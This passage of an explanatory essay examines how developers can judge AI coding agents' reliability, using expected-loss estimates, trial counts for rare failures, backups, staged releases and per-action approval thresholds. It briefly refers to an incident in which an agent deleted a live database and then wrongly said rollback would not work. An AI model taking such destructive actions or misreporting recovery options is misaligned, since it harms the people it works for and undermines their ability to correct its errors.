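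Backups limit the damage when a bad change gets through. If a company copies its database every hour, it loses at most an hour of data, provided the agent cannot delete the copies and staff have practised restoring them. Lemkin's recovery shows why practice is useful. The agent had said that rollback would not work, which could have persuaded someone else not to try. Restoring a backup does not undo emails or payments that the agent has already sent.

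In a staged release, a company gives new code to a small share of users first, perhaps 1%, and watches for errors before continuing. If the code locks people out of their accounts, the other 99% never see the problem. This works well for faults that show up quickly, but if the new login code accepts empty passwords, ordinary users will probably never notice, and the company could complete the release without a complaint.

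### What a failure is expected to cost

A developer can combine these considerations in a simple estimate:

expected loss = failure rate × share undetected × cost.

An "undetected" failure here is one that nobody catches before it does harm. A deleted database counts as undetected even if a developer notices it within seconds, because the deletion has already done harm. The figures below are invented.

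| Job | Failure rate | Undetected | Cost of a failure | Expected loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible code edit, reviewed | 10% | 20% | $200 | $4 |
| Change to a live database, no safeguards | 0.1% | 100% | $500,000 | $500 |
| The same, with a person approving it | 0.1% | 10% | $500,000 | $50 |
| The same, with a backup but no approval | 0.1% | 100% | $5,000 | $5 |
| The same, with both | 0.1% | 10% | $5,000 | $0.50 |

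The agent is 100 times more reliable on the database than on the code edit, but without safeguards its expected loss on the database is 125 times higher. A good backup reduces that loss almost to the level of the code edit, even if the agent doesn't improve.

Checking also costs money. Review reduces the expected loss on the code edit from $20 to $4, but if it takes a developer 15 minutes at $100 an hour, it costs $25, which is more than it saves. The same 15 minutes spent on approving the unprotected database change would save $450. These figures may understate the value of code review, because agents do worse on code that already contains an unnoticed mistake. If other work will build on the edit, a fault could cost much more than $200.

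Expected loss is also a poor guide when a single failure could be ruinous. A 0.1% chance of losing $500,000 and a certain loss of $500 have the same expected loss, but only the first could put a small company out of business. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason.

Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of a violation. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a serious violation in 1%. That score seems far too high for the second agent if a serious violation means a deleted database, because the costs in the table above differ by a factor of 2,500, while the severities differ only by a factor of four.

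### How much testing a rare failure requires

The estimate depends on knowing the failure rate, which is hard when failures are rare. Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−fn).

If an agent fails at rate f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials falls to 5% when fn is about 3. So n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

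| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 125,000 | 375,000 |

The last row is the failure rate at which the unprotected database change would have the same expected loss as the code edit, $4. No ordinary team could run enough trials to verify a rate that low. Besides protecting data, the backup greatly reduces the testing needed, because a failure rate of 0.08% would then be low enough, and verifying that takes 3,750 trials.

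If an agent fails once in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.6%, compared with 1% if it never fails. Even if an agent completed all 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 test, that would show only with 95% confidence that its failure rate on similar tasks was below about 1.3%.

The trials also have to resemble the agent's actual work. Three hundred successful runs of the login repair would be good evidence about that repair but very little about anything else. The grading must detect failures, because a clean record is worthless if the tests accept a login without a password. The system also has to stay the same throughout the trials. A team that gives an agent 20 jobs a day would need 150 working days, or about seven months, to collect 3,000 trials. By then it would probably have switched to a newer model, and some of the evidence would no longer apply.

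According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets a far stricter target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead test the parts, analyse how each can fail, and provide backups that are unlikely to fail together. If three independent systems each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion.

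Software teams can use the same approach by combining tests, approvals and backups. Running three copies of one model doesn't give the same benefit, since the copies are likely to make the same mistake. Most software doesn't need to meet aviation's target. For example, a broken button on a shopping site is annoying, but the repair can wait until the next day.

### How much reliability is enough

The estimate also shows why an agent should be more reliable before a developer gives it more autonomy. Rearranging it gives the highest acceptable failure rate:

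failure rate = acceptable loss / (share undetected × cost).

Suppose a faulty login change would cost $1,000 after release, and the developer accepts an expected loss of $5 per change. If careful review catches 95% of faults, the agent can be allowed to fail on one change in 10. If the developer relies on tests that catch half of the faults, the limit is one in 100, and with no checks it is one in 200. Showing that the agent meets these limits takes 30, 300 and 600 trials without a failure, respectively.

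More autonomy often increases the harm a failure can do. An agent that works all night can build ten more changes on a faulty one, and an agent that can release code affects users, unlike one that only proposes it. A single reliability threshold for autonomous agents would therefore be too strict for some jobs and far too lax for others. It makes more sense to set a threshold for each kind of action, so that the same agent might edit code freely but need approval to access live data.

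One objection is that people fail too. In a METR study, maintainers would have rejected almost a third of the human fixes that their own projects had merged. In another study, projects reversed Claude Code's changes about as often as people's. A company that holds agents to a standard its own staff could not meet may leave the work to people who make more mistakes.

Waiting for review also costs money. While a repair to the login code sits in a review queue, anyone can log in without a password. Suppose this flaw costs an expected $1,000 a day and review takes two days, so waiting costs $2,000. If 10% of unreviewed repairs fail, and each failure costs another $5,000, releasing the repair immediately has an expected cost of $500. The company should therefore release the repair and review it afterwards.

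The objection is convincing for work that someone can easily undo, where the fair comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the job. It is weaker for live databases and payments. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so one flaw can cause the same failure in many companies at once, whereas employees rarely all make the same mistake at the same time. Agents also do far more work than people, so they make more errors even at the same error rate. Most companies already protect such systems against mistakes by their own staff, however good an employee's record is. They restrict who can delete live data, require a second person's approval and keep backups.
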